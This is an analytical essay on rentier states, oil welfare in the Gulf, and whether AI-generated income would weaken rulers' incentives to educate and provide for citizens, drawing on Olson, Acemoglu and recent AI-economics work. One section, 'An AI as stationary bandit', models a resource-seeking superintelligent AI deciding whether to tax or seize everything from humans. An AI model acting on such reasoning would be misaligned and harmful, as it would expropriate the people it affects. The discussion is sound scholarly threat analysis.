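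Their account of Oman draws on British diplomatic records of what Sultan Qaboos said in private about the need for development. British officials had installed him and had reason to make him look good, but they had complained freely about his father, Said. The effect of the threat is harder to separate from the effect of the change of ruler. Qaboos had criticized his father before the coup and may simply have wanted to develop the country, and Britain was also pressing for development. But the family and the British removed Said because they feared a revolution, so even if Qaboos was unusually generous, the threat explains why he came to power when he did.

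Eibl and Hertog found similar sequences in the other Gulf monarchies, including some that had neither a colonial power nor a palace coup. In Kuwait in 1958, a reported 20,000 school students attended an Arab nationalist rally, in a country of barely 200,000 people. The ruling family then greatly expanded welfare. Qatar's ruler answered protests in 1963 mainly with material promises, and public services grew rapidly for the rest of the decade. In 1962, Crown Prince Faisal of Saudi Arabia promised political reform as well as better schools and health care. He improved welfare but did not deliver the political reform.

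Abu Dhabi followed the Omani pattern. Its ruler, Shakhbut, was reluctant to spend the oil money, and British diplomats predicted that this would eventually lead to revolution. In 1966 his brother Zayed replaced him with British support and immediately started a development programme. Welfare probably helped rulers to calm opposition, but Bahrain is the exception. Its rulers spent more than half of the budget on health and education in 1964, yet unrest has continued there ever since.

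Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, argue that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while handing over a small share can trigger it. They also find that direct payments to people prevent violence more effectively than payments to local governments. If they are right, a ruler has some reason to share either a lot, as Qaboos did, or almost nothing, as Obiang did.

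### The test in other countries

All of the Arabian oil monarchies eventually faced nationalist movements, so comparing them with one another cannot show what would have happened without a threat. Eibl and Hertog therefore tested the claim on countries around the world since 1950. They counted a country as threatened from the first year experts judged an anti-system movement to be a substantial threat to the regime, and as oil-rich if it had consistently received at least $500 in oil rents per person.

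For each threatened country, they used a synthetic control, a combination of countries without such a threat, to estimate how schooling and health would have developed had there been no threat. They chose the combination to closely match the threatened country's path before the threat began. Any gap that opened afterwards is the estimated effect of the threat.

The table gives the average effects over the following 15 years, as reported in *From Rents to Welfare*. The scales for access to health care and schooling run from 0, where at least 75 percent of people are denied decent basic provision, to 4, where fewer than 5 percent are.

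| Kind of threat and country | Access to health care | Access to schooling | Primary enrolment (points) | Secondary enrolment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of the centre, oil-rich | +0.25 | +0.22 | +9.7 | +15.0 |
| Takeover of the centre, oil-poor | −0.01 (unclear) | −0.09 (weak) | −5.9 | −0.5 (unclear) |
| Separatist, oil-rich | +0.06 (unclear) | +0.36 | −8.9 | +0.4 (unclear) |
| Separatist, oil-poor | +0.05 (unclear) | −0.12 | +11.5 | −5.5 |

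Only the first row shows improvement on all four measures, as Eibl and Hertog predicted. The result held when they left out the Middle East and North Africa, and when they left out regimes that relied heavily on a foreign power. A second method gave similar results for everything except primary enrolment.

The 15-point rise in secondary enrolment is large, but it comes from only nine threatened countries. The other rows show that estimates from such small groups can be unreliable. For primary enrolment under separatist threats, the estimates are −8.9 from three countries and +11.5 from four. Both are highly significant under the method, but neither fits the theory well. The agreement among all four measures in the first row is therefore better evidence than the size of any one of them. The effects on access are also modest, about a quarter of a step on a scale of 0 to 4.

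Eibl and Hertog's finding that threatened oil rulers become more generous has limits. When they separated left-wing movements from religious and right-wing ones, only the left-wing ones clearly led to better welfare. This is plausible because left-wing rebels demand schools and clinics and a ruler can outbid them, while religious rebels may want something he can't provide with money. But there were few non-left-wing cases, so the difference is uncertain. The pattern also did not appear when they replaced oil rents with mineral rents or foreign aid, which were much smaller.

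They acknowledge that threats do not arise at random. A ruler who neglects his people may provoke the rebellion that later forces him to provide for them. They argue that this would bias the results against their claim, because welfare would have been declining before the threat. Their method also could not test whether oil-rich rulers who face no threat provide less than rulers without oil. The evidence that a threat improves welfare is therefore stronger than the evidence that its absence leads to neglect. For the latter, they rely on the formal models and on cases such as Equatorial Guinea and Oman under Said.

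Rulers did not become less repressive when they became more generous. In every group of countries, with or without oil, repression rose after an anti-system movement appeared. The left-wing movements that prompted Oman's welfare system had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but the government has continued to provide generous services. Eibl and Hertog suggest that benefits are hard to withdraw because cuts give the opposition something to organize around.

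### The workers the Gulf needed

The Gulf monarchies provide for their citizens even though they depend very little on their citizens' work. Citizens typically receive free schooling and health care, and many have comfortable government jobs. Foreigners do most of the work in private companies, and in Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates they outnumber the citizens.

The Gulf economies need migrants' labour, but migrants have been treated far worse than citizens. Under the *kafala* sponsorship system, a migrant's right to stay in the country depended on his employer. For decades a construction worker in Qatar generally needed his employer's permission to change jobs, and often to go home. Qatar removed most of these requirements by 2020, after years of criticism ahead of the 2022 football World Cup, which it hosted. But migrants still have little prospect of becoming citizens there,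 however long they stay.

Olson's argument implies that a ruler should look after the people who produce his income, but it assumes that he has to keep them productive himself. The Gulf states seem to neglect these people, and there the assumption fails. An employer can hire a young man whom Nepal or Bangladesh has already fed and schooled, send him home when he is ill or old, and replace him. Being useful protects people only if they would be hard to replace, so the employer has no more reason to invest in the worker's health than a roving bandit has to leave a farmer his ox.

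Citizens have advantages unrelated to work. The ruling families cannot deport them, they were the people most likely to join a revolution in the 1950s and 1960s, and there are few of them. Eibl notes in *Why are there different welfare states in the Middle East and North Africa* that the Gulf regimes with plentiful oil and scarce labour have all established generous welfare, while the region's labour-abundant countries have a more mixed record. The same promises would have been much more expensive for a ruler with little oil per citizen.

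### What oil rulers still need

Even a ruler who lives on oil and needs no taxes needs people to run the wells, pipelines and ports, and a small number of these workers can do great damage by stopping work. Iran's oil workers went on strike in late 1978 and cut production to a fraction of its usual level. The shah had spent much of Iran's oil money on his armed forces, but he fled in January 1979. The strike shows that a state with few productive workers can still depend heavily on them, but it was only one part of a mass revolution, so it does not show that oil workers alone can overthrow a government.

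He also needs soldiers and police who will obey him. Eibl and Hertog's explanation of Omani welfare depends on this, because one risk of repression is that the security forces change sides. A ruler certain of his soldiers' loyalty would have had less reason to buy off the rebels' supporters.

Rent in Mahdavy's sense also comes from abroad, so a ruler who lives on it needs foreign buyers. Foreign governments can refuse to buy his oil, as most refused to buy Iraq's after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But buyers have rarely used this power to make rulers treat their subjects better. They kept buying Equatorial Guinea's oil while its people remained poor.

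Foreign protectors have had more influence, though not always in the same direction. British officials pressed Oman's sultans to build schools and hospitals because they feared a revolution. Iran sent troops to help Qaboos from late 1972, after he had begun to expand welfare. In other countries, foreign support can let a ruler rely on repression instead of winning over his people. Iraq, a powerful neighbour, claimed Kuwait's territory. Kuwait's ruling family allowed its citizens more political participation than the other Gulf monarchies did, and one explanation is that the family needed legitimacy abroad to get protection. Another is that Kuwaitis demanded a say and were organized well enough to get it.

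## How the calculation changes when machines produce the income

A ruler who lives on oil revenue still needs people to run the wells, soldiers who will obey him and foreigners to buy the oil. A controller of AI might eventually need few people for any of this, because AI systems and robots could do the jobs an oil ruler has to pay people to do. But a large machine income would not by itself end his reason to provide for his subjects, which depends on how much they can still produce and what else he could buy with the money.

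### Why a rich ruler might still build

The calculation here extends the earlier example of the autocrat who taxes his subjects at 50 percent. It is an illustration with invented numbers and comes from none of the works named in this section. Write the subjects' total income as

Y = A(1 − t)√G

where t and G are the tax rate and public goods, as before, and A, which was 20 in the earlier example, is how productive people are when they use those goods. Now give the ruler a machine income of M as well, which he receives whatever his subjects do. He maximizes

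M + tY − G

His best tax rate is still 50 percent, which brings in (A/4)√G. Another unit of public goods adds A/(8√G) to that revenue. He stops when the gain has fallen to 1, so his best amount of public goods is

G = (A/8)²

The amount the ruler spends on public goods does not depend on M, his income from machines, just as it did not depend on oil income. With A at 20, he spends 6.25 whether his machines earn him nothing or a thousand times as much as his subjects do. Similarly, a landlord who wins the lottery still has a reason to mend a roof if the repair raises the rent by more than it costs.

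Suppose machines can do much of what his subjects do, so that their work sells for less and A falls from 20 to 10. He cuts public goods to about 1.6, a quarter of the old amount. His subjects' income also falls by three-quarters, from 25 to 6.25, because they are half as productive and have worse roads and courts.

He makes the same cut if A stays at 20 but he finds a better use for his money. Suppose he pays for public goods at the start of the year, collects taxes at the end, and could instead buy machines that return 2 for every 1 he spends. A unit of public goods now has to bring him 2 in tax, which means adding 4 to his subjects' income, so he again stops at about 1.6.

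| Illustration | Public goods | Subjects' income | Subjects keep after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 20, with or without machine income | 6.25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| A = 10 | 1.6 | 6.25 | 3.1 |
| A = 20, money elsewhere returns 2 for 1 | 1.6 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| A = 10, money elsewhere returns 2 for 1 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| A = 40 | 25 | 100 | 50 |

A ruler's wealth can even help his subjects. If he has little to spend and many machines to buy, he will neglect the roads. A rich enough ruler buys machines until the next one would return only what it cost, and then he spends 6.25 on roads again. But if he never runs out of machines worth buying, he will keep neglecting the roads. That could happen if AI systems designed and built more AI systems, at least until land, energy or raw materials ran short.

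*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) studies a related threshold called "breakaway", at which the owners of capital and AI save enough from their own income to pay for all further automation. Today, workers' savings pay for some new machines. After breakaway, investors no longer need those savings, so they have one less reason to care what workers earn.

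The last row of the table shows that AI could also lead a ruler to spend more on public goods, four times as much if it made people twice as productive. In Edhan and Hellman's model, adding more AI workers lowers total labour income if they are close substitutes for people and raises it otherwise. They also find that near full automation, total labour income can shrink because fewer jobs need a human, even while pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. A ruler who taxes everyone's income collects a share of the total, so good wages for the people who still have jobs would be poor evidence that he still has much of a stake in his subjects.

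### Power stations and schools

The example treats all public goods as one thing, but machines also need some of them. A data centre needs electricity, roads for deliveries, police who stop thieves and courts that enforce contracts, but not primary schools or maternity wards.

Suppose the ruler owns machines that earn 10√G using the same power lines and courts as his subjects, whose productivity has fallen to 10. He now gains 10√G from the machines and 2.5√G in tax, or 12.5√G in total, so he spends about 39 on these shared goods. His subjects earn about 31 and keep about 16, which is more than they kept when they were twice as productive and he had no machines. If the shared goods were schools, which don't help the machines, he would spend about 1.6.

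*AI and the Economy* (2026) makes the hopeful case that AI will raise government revenue, that governments will spend it on infrastructure, education, research and courts, and that this spending will make private businesses more productive. The argument is sound for goods that machines use, but for education it works only if educated people remain productive, or if the government wants them educated for their own sake.

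Subjects also can't always share the services that a ruler provides for his machines. A household can't use the power that a data centre has already used, so a ruler could build many power stations and still leave his subjects with less electricity than before. He could also set up courts that quickly hear companies' contract disputes but never hear tenants' complaints. The more easily he can reserve a service for his machines, the less his subjects gain from his interest in providing it.

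Schools are also vulnerable because a ruler benefits from them only years later. A child who starts school this year will begin work in the late 2030s, so a ruler who expects machines to do most jobs by then has reason to cut schools now, even though teachers and parents are still as productive as ever.

### The case for worry

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well both because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they can't function without human work and thought, which limits how badly they can treat people. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this dependence because we have never seen a society without it.

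Their account of the state is close to Olson's. States have had a reason to educate people and extend political rights because they needed citizens to work, pay taxes, fight and staff the administration. If AI systems did most of the work, states would get most of their revenue from AI profits and would have less reason to develop people's skills. Governments would also depend less on their own staff, because AI could replace officials and soldiers who might refuse an order.

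Nobody has to plan any of this. Companies adopt AI because their competitors do, and states adopt it because they fear falling behind other states. When people and firms expect machines to take over a skill, they stop investing in it, which makes the replacement more likely. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that people as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

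They also see a problem with the obvious remedy for lost wages, which is to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens whose taxes once funded the state would then depend on its payments, so they would have less economic leverage over the government and it would have much more over them.

Drago and Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) makes the same case with more emphasis on money. They argue that powerful states and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits, or can threaten their hold on power. Their main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define, following OpenAI, as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Once states and companies have AGI, they argue, the return on investing in people disappears.

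They explain how AI differs from earlier technology with the example of a company that gives its analysts laptops. A laptop can't do an analyst's job, so the company profits by keeping the analysts and making them more productive. They then imagine an AI system in 2030 that works faster and better than any junior analyst and costs $10,000 a year. The company now profits by not hiring analysts. In the terms of the example above, the laptop raises A and the AI system lowers it.

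Their argument is named after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than others. Drago compares AGI with oil more fully in an earlier essay, also called *The Intelligence Curse*. Both take a great deal of capital to exploit, and a few companies and states are likely to control them. Both are also predictable. Drivers know what they will get from a petrol station, and a company that can buy intelligence of a known quality will not need to search for talented people and hope that it has judged them correctly.

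Drago and Laine answer the common claim that some jobs will always go to humans by arguing that someone has to pay the salaries. Most parents would prefer a human teacher, for example, but parents without wages can't pay one, and a government that gains nothing from educated workers has no financial reason to.

A similar reply is that companies need customers. Suppose a company gave people 100 to spend on its products, which cost 60 to make. It would get its 100 back but lose the 60 it spent making the products, so it would do better to keep them or make something else. Each company would like other companies' workers to have money, but none gains by handing it out. Drago and Laine expect the owners of AI to direct production to their own ends instead, such as security, luxury or settling Mars.

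### How far the oil comparison holds

Drago and Laine think AI would give rulers worse incentives than oil does. Oil states still need people to manage the industry and staff the government, and they have a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out or lose its buyers. AI would replace many of those people and keep improving.

The record of oil states only partly supports the comparison. Oil has helped autocrats stay in power, but it has not always led them to neglect schools and clinics, as Oman shows. Drago and Laine discuss Oman and accept that threats of revolt have pushed some rulers to provide welfare, but they doubt this would last once governments had AI to watch for threats.

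Their use of the Democratic Republic of the Congo is weaker. They contrast its untapped minerals, worth over $24 trillion, with the poverty of its people. But unmined ore gives a ruler no income, and the country has been through two major wars since 1996. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes further and wrongly lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty. The incentive argument doesn't depend on either example, but writers who assume that rents always impoverish people miss the cases that show what else can protect them.

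Norway, another of Drago and Laine's examples, used its oil money to benefit its people. They attribute this to the strong democracy and capable civil service it had before it found oil. This matters for AI because the companies that now lead its development are mostly in the United States, where people already have votes, courts and a claim on public money, none of which worked in Equatorial Guinea when the oil arrived.

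### An AI as stationary bandit

The controller in these arguments can be a government or a company. Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, asks in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* what would happen if the controller were an AI system far more capable than people. He assumes that the AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants to acquire resources. Many writers on AI safety expect such a system to destroy humanity, but Thompson uses Olson's theory to argue that it might find taxing people more profitable.

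In his example the AI wants zinc, which people own and produce. If governments can punish theft at a reasonable cost, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, it takes only some of the zinc, because people would otherwise move their productive capacity to a rival AI.

The closest case to Olson's is a single dominant AI that people cannot escape. It can seize everything once or tax people every year, which is the choice the ruler faced in the earlier discussion of time horizons. Thompson arrives at the same patience condition, in which S is the one-off seizure, s the smaller yearly takings after it and T the yearly tax. Taxing pays if

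δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

He expects an AI to be patient, since it can make backup copies of itself and has no natural lifespan. It might bind itself to a fixed tax schedule so that people would produce more. If it enslaved people, it would still have a reason to provide them with food, education and medical care when this increased what it could extract from them. He also warns against a proposal to make AI systems safer by having them care only about the near future, because a powerful AI that did so would have more reason to plunder.

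Even an AI that has only one chance to steal might trade. People could produce only what they need to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing, until the AI paid them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if the AI is impatient and people can neither punish it nor escape to a rival.

### When the land pays better without the people

Thompson's conclusion also requires T to be larger than s, a condition he builds into his payoffs. In his model, s is small because people stop making zinc after the AI takes everything. He does not count what the AI could produce for itself with the land, mines and energy it has seized.

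In the earlier example, S is 100 and T is 40. When s is 10, an AI will tax if it values next year's income at two-thirds or more of this year's. If its machines work the seized mines, s rises.

| Yearly income after seizing everything (s) | Smallest δ at which taxing pays |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 40 or more | none below 1 |

Once s reaches T, the AI does better by seizing however patient it is, because it gains more in the first year and loses nothing afterwards.

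Patience can then make matters worse. Suppose that after seizing everything the AI gets only 10 a year for the ten years it spends building machines, and 60 a year after that. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and seizing about 347, so it taxes. If δ is 0.95, taxing is worth 800 and seizing about 859, so it seizes. The more patient AI seizes because it gives more weight to the later years, when the machines bring in more than taxes would.

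Landlords in the Scottish Highlands faced a similar choice. From the late eighteenth century, many evicted tenant farmers because sheep farmers would pay much more for the land. The landlords were not about to lose their estates, so a short time horizon does not explain the evictions. Many moved the families to the coast to gather and burn kelp, whose ash had industrial uses, and opposed emigration while they needed the workers. After kelp prices collapsed in the 1820s, some paid for their tenants to leave. The comparison is limited because landlords were subject to the law and their tenants had somewhere to go, but it shows that secure owners can lose interest in people when something else pays better.

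Thompson's other protections weaken for the same reason. A rival AI has no reason to tempt people away if they bring nothing it wants. People who threaten to stop producing zinc can't influence an AI that mines its own. His claim that an AI would rather ignore people living at subsistence than rob them also assumes they have nothing but a little zinc, but they would still be living on land.

He does consider an AI that needs no human inputs. He writes that it would have little reason to steal but might cause great harm as a side effect, for example through pollution. People could then pay it to stop, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But they would also need something to pay with, and an AI that needs nothing from people is hard to bribe.

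Building machines takes time, and plenty of land is far from any power line, so T could stay above s in many places for years. Thompson's argument is therefore a good reason to expect restraint for as long as people produce something that a powerful AI wants and can't get without them using fewer resources.

### Comparative advantage and the cost of staying alive

Thompson argues in a footnote that human work would keep its value even if an AI were better than people at everything, including mining zinc. Time the AI spent on zinc would be time it couldn't spend on harder problems such as interstellar engineering, so it would gain by leaving the mining to people. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it explains why a surgeon who types fast may still hire a typist.

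Suppose a machine can dig 100 sacks of ore a day and a worker can dig 2. If the machine could instead earn $50,000 a day designing equipment, using it to dig 2 sacks costs its owner $1,000 in lost design income. The owner gains by hiring the worker for any wage below $1,000 a day. The worker can therefore earn a very good living despite digging only a fiftieth as much as the machine.

The result depends on machines being scarce. If the owner can get another machine for $1,000 a day, he will pay at most $20 for 2 sacks. If the price falls to $100 a day, he will pay at most $2. Trade still makes both sides better off, but the theory of comparative advantage does not ensure that the worker can live on his share, and he can't if food and shelter cost $5 a day.

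Drago and Laine cite the researcher Matthew Barnett, who gives several reasons why AI could push wages below subsistence. A huge supply of machine workers would make capital, rather than labour, the scarce input. Fixed inputs such as land would take a growing share of output, as they did in poor farming societies. People also need a minimum amount of food to live, and machines don't. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems could outbid people for land and energy, making necessities more expensive even as the economy grew.

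The usual theory of trade also assumes that both sides keep what they own. A country with poor soil still has its soil, and it can feed itself if a trade deal falls through. A worker facing Thompson's dominant AI has no such security, because the field that feeds him could hold solar panels. The AI would compare his 2 sacks with what it could make from his field. American farmers made a similar comparison about horses and mules, whose numbers on farms fell from about 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still do some work, but for most farmers it no longer justified the land and money needed to keep them.

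People can work for wages below subsistence if they have another source of income, such as savings, a garden or a pension. A ruler could tax these wages but would collect very little. If people had nothing else to live on, keeping each worker alive would cost him more than the work was worth. For the same reason, Olson's foragers were not worth capturing.

Several things could keep wages higher than this. Computer chips and electricity could remain scarce. AI could make food and housing much cheaper. People with money may keep paying for human nurses, actors and priests. Wages could also rise for a while before falling. Kulveit and colleagues reproduce this pattern from a simulation by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow while machines take over some tasks, then collapse before machines can do every task. Rising wages during the early years of AI would therefore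 fit both the hopeful view and the worried one.

### What governments live on now

In late 2026, governments in rich countries still depend heavily on human work. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe labour income as the main source of revenue for advanced economies, supplemented by taxes on consumption. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in roughly half of tax revenue, and most of that comes from wages. Drago and Laine put the share from corporate taxes at 11.5 percent in 2022. They put oil's share of government revenue at about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and suggest watching for other governments' accounts to start looking like those two countries'.

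Korinek and Lockwood prove that the most a government can raise from labour taxes, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100 percent. For example, if wages are 60 percent of national income, a 40 percent tax on them raises 24 percent of national income. If wages fall to 10 percent, the same tax raises 4 percent, and even a 100 percent tax would raise only 10 percent. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that existing tax systems do not treat AI systems as taxable persons, so a company that replaces an employee with an AI system stops paying payroll tax on the job.

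Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, used a model to estimate how modest further automation would affect the 27 countries of the European Union, which tax labour more heavily than capital. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in the market sector and 2.5 percent in public services. The economy grows by 12 percent and wages rise, but if public services keep up with what people want, the budget deficit rises by nearly 1 percent of national income.

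Almost all of this comes from the change in who earns the income. If a government taxes wages at 40 percent and profits at 20 percent (invented rates), it loses revenue worth 1 percent of national income when 5 percent of national income moves from wages to profits. For now, such a government collects more from an extra euro of wages than from an extra euro of profit, which gives it a reason to favour workers. But it could also make up the lost revenue by taxing AI profits more, which would weaken that reason.

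The deficit falls by about 1.5 percent of national income if governments hold public services at their old level. Bastani and colleagues calculate that services could grow by 7.3 percent without adding to the deficit, but people would want growth of 11.3 percent. Even a government that cared about its citizens would be under some pressure to let schools and hospitals shrink as a share of a growing economy.

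The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, considers the worry overstated. Its *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) argues that the tax base would erode only if labour's share fell dramatically for many years, which is unlikely because displaced workers will find other jobs. In support of this view, labour's share of American income has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century, through tractors, electricity and computers, as Kulveit and colleagues themselves note. But the argument depends on AI resembling those technologies, which is disputed. Displaced workers could also find new jobs that pay much less, in which case the tax base would not recover even though employment did.

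AI's measured effects on employment have so far been small and uneven. Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, while older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. In the same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in Danish records. Both studies cover the first few years of chatbots, so they are weak evidence about more capable systems, but they suggest that A has not yet fallen much for most people.

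Governments that lose labour taxes can find other revenue. Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption while people are still the main consumers, and taxing the capital of AI systems later, when those systems use most resources for their own purposes. They compare the tax on capital to deciding how much of a growing forest to cut each year. In a simple version of the problem, the best yearly rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4 percent. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* urges governments to tax the use of AI, measured in the small units of text it processes, before they lose the incentive.

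These taxes would replace the revenue without restoring the reason Olson gave for rulers to provide for their people. A government that pays a jobless man 100 and taxes his spending at 20 percent gets back 20 of its own money, so it would have 80 more if it paid him nothing. Korinek and Lockwood assume a government that wants to use the revenue for its citizens. A controller who cared only about himself could tax AI capital at the same rate and keep everything he collected.

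## Fear of revolt and need for soldiers

A controller who kept all the revenue from AI would leave many people with little to lose. They could riot or try to overthrow him, and rulers have often paid their subjects to prevent this, as Oman's sultan did after rebels threatened him. Rulers have also needed subjects to fight foreign enemies and to put down other subjects. These reasons depend on people's ability to fight, so they could outlast the value of people's work. But AI might weaken these reasons too, by making revolts easier to stop and soldiers easier to replace.

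### When a revolt would pay

Acemoglu (2019), in *Lecture 8. Institutional Change and Democratization*, gives a one-line condition for revolt. A small, rich elite governs a poor majority. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys a fraction μ of the country's output for good. The poor share whatever is left and the elite get nothing. If the elite's share of income is θ, a revolt pays when

θ > μ

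Suppose that income is 100 a year, of which the elite get 60 and the poor get 40. A revolt that destroys 40 percent of income leaves 60 for the poor, who gain 20 a year. A revolt that destroys 70 percent leaves them 30, so they are better off not revolting.

The damage μ from a revolt varies from year to year. In most years the poor are too scattered to organize, and the model treats a revolt then as destroying everything. After a lost war or a bad harvest, they may be able to organize. Even people without votes therefore have some influence over policy. Acemoglu (2026), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, calls this de facto power, as opposed to power granted by law.

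The model leaves out Olson's collective action problem, which gives everyone a reason to stay at home and let others risk being shot. Acemoglu avoids the problem by assuming that only the rebels share the gains. Real rebels can rarely keep the gains to themselves, which is one reason revolts are rarer than the condition implies.

### Why a promise is not enough

Suppose μ is 0.4 this year, so a revolt would raise the poor's income from 40 to 60. Suppose too that the elite can transfer at most 30 a year to them, because higher taxes would drive income out of the elite's reach. That is more than the 20 a year the poor would gain by revolting. But once the crowds disperse, the elite have no reason to pay again next year.

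Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that this is why European elites gave people votes instead of money. Voters could go on taxing the rich after the threat of revolt had passed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining its economics prize to Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson, cited the same kind of commitment problem as a reason bad institutions persist.

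Let q be the chance that a serious threat arises in any year, and δ the weight people put on next year's income. Payments made only in threatening years prevent a revolt if

30 × (1 − δ(1 − q)) ≥ 20

If δ is 0.9, q must be at least 0.63. The table shows the total the poor would expect to receive, counting all future years, if they accepted the elite's offer during a threat. Revolt is worth 600 to them, and the vote is worth 700 because it brings them 30 every year.

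| Chance of a threat each year (illustration) | Elite pay only in threatening years | Elite also pay in quiet years, for fear of the next revolt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 435 | 513 |
| 10 percent | 457 | 686 |
| 70 percent | 619 | 700 |

The last column relaxes the basic model's assumption that the elite consider only the present danger. They might keep a promise if they believed that breaking it would bring a revolt at the next opportunity. Acemoglu shows that this makes larger transfers credible, within limits. In the example, these transfers are enough to prevent a revolt if threats come once in ten years. If threats come once in fifty years, the elite would rather stop paying during the decades of peace, so the poor revolt unless they get the vote.

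The model therefore implies that a permanently strong opposition may get money without gaining the right to vote, because the elite have to keep paying it. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century while a Prussian oligarchy kept power. Britain, which had no strong socialist party, extended the vote.

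### The alternative of shooting

The elite can also use force. In the lecture's model, repression always works and costs a fraction of everyone's income. The elite choose it when it costs them less than giving way. The rich have more to lose from democracy in a very unequal country, so they are more willing to use force there. In a very equal country, the poor have no reason to revolt. The model therefore predicts democracy mostly at moderate levels of inequality.

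Repression sometimes fails, often because soldiers won't carry it out. Suppose it fails with probability f and the elite then lose everything. In the example they keep 60 a year if it works, and 30 if they grant the vote. Leaving later threats aside, they give way when

f × 60 > 30

Rulers will risk repression if f, the chance that it fails, is below one-half. More generally, they concede when the income they expect to lose in a revolt exceeds the cost of the concession. AI could affect revolts mainly by changing f.

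### Riots and the British vote

In 1831 Earl Grey, the prime minister, introduced a bill to let more men vote. He told Parliament that he opposed universal suffrage and said, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." The bill became the Great Reform Act of 1832.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether fear of revolt affected votes. Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, English farm labourers burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money in the Swing riots, named after the fictitious "Captain Swing" whose signature appeared on their threatening letters. Parliamentary elections took place just before and just after the main wave of riots. The second, in 1831, was in effect a referendum on the reform bill, which Grey's Whigs supported and nearly all Tories opposed.

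Aidt and Franck located 2,818 riots and counted how many happened within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Each extra riot raised the share of a constituency's seats won by reformers by about 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for earlier election results and local conditions. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect, and the riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election.

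The riots had spread along the roads from Sevenoaks, a village in Kent, so the economists also used walking time from Sevenoaks to predict how many riots a place had. It is hard to see how walking time would affect local opinion about Parliament except through the riots. This method and another that matched similar constituencies gave effects two to five times as large.

The reformers' share of seats rose from 42.9 to 56.6 percent between the elections. Aidt and Franck say their lowest estimate explains about half of this rise, but the increase they report, to 48.1 percent, is closer to two-fifths of it. Either way the effect is large. The study is better evidence than Grey's speech, because a politician asking rich men to share power would naturally tell them the alternative was worse.

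But the rioters did not gain the vote. The Act enfranchised townsmen occupying property worth at least £10 a year, and the electorate grew from 2 or 3 percent of the population to between 4 and 6 percent. The government used troops and courts against the labourers, with the Tories' tacit support. Reform may have worked by winning over the middle class, who might otherwise have led the poor, in which case fear of the poor led to a concession to the middle class.

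*What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck 2019), a later study of a Commons vote on the bill, compares fear of revolt with two other explanations, public opinion and political advantage. Public opinion is a serious alternative, because the average constituency sent Parliament about 1.7 petitions for reform and 0.26 against it.

The later British reforms partly support the threat explanation. Lord John Russell proposed extending the vote several times in the 1850s, but the Commons saw no need for it. In 1867, after an economic slump and riots in Hyde Park, Parliament passed a reform that made working-class men the majority of voters in every urban constituency. Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015), a column by economists, reports that in Africa riots brought on by drought raised the chance of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points.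 But drought also ruins harvests and government budgets, which could bring down an autocrat without any riot.

Rulers who fear revolt sometimes give up land instead of extending the vote. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in its 1949 reform, and Taiwan about a quarter between 1949 and 1953, while Communists were winning the war in China. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that land removed much of the reason to revolt. Farmers who own their land do not have to trust a promise of yearly payments. Neither South Korea nor Taiwan became democratic until much later.

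### Schools that taught obedience

Governments also built schools because they feared revolt. Most European and Latin American countries had the majority of children in primary school before becoming democracies. Olson's ruler would educate people to make them more productive, but the political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues that many actual rulers did so to make their subjects obedient.

Frederick II of Prussia worried that peasants who learned too much would leave for the cities. According to *Obedience School*, Econlib's review of Paglayan's book, his advisers' answer was to give rural schools a separate curriculum that would be useless for getting a city job. The Prussians shared Sultan Said's fear of educated subjects, but they thought the right kind of school would prevent rebellion.

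Paglayan tested the idea with data from 40 European and Latin American countries from 1828 to 2015. She compared countries that had a civil war with countries that had not, before and after the fighting. In the 12 cases of civil war under undemocratic governments, about 20 percent of children were in primary school before the war. Twenty years after the war began, enrolment was about 11 percentage points higher than if it had followed the trend in the other countries. Enrolment had not been rising unusually fast before the wars.

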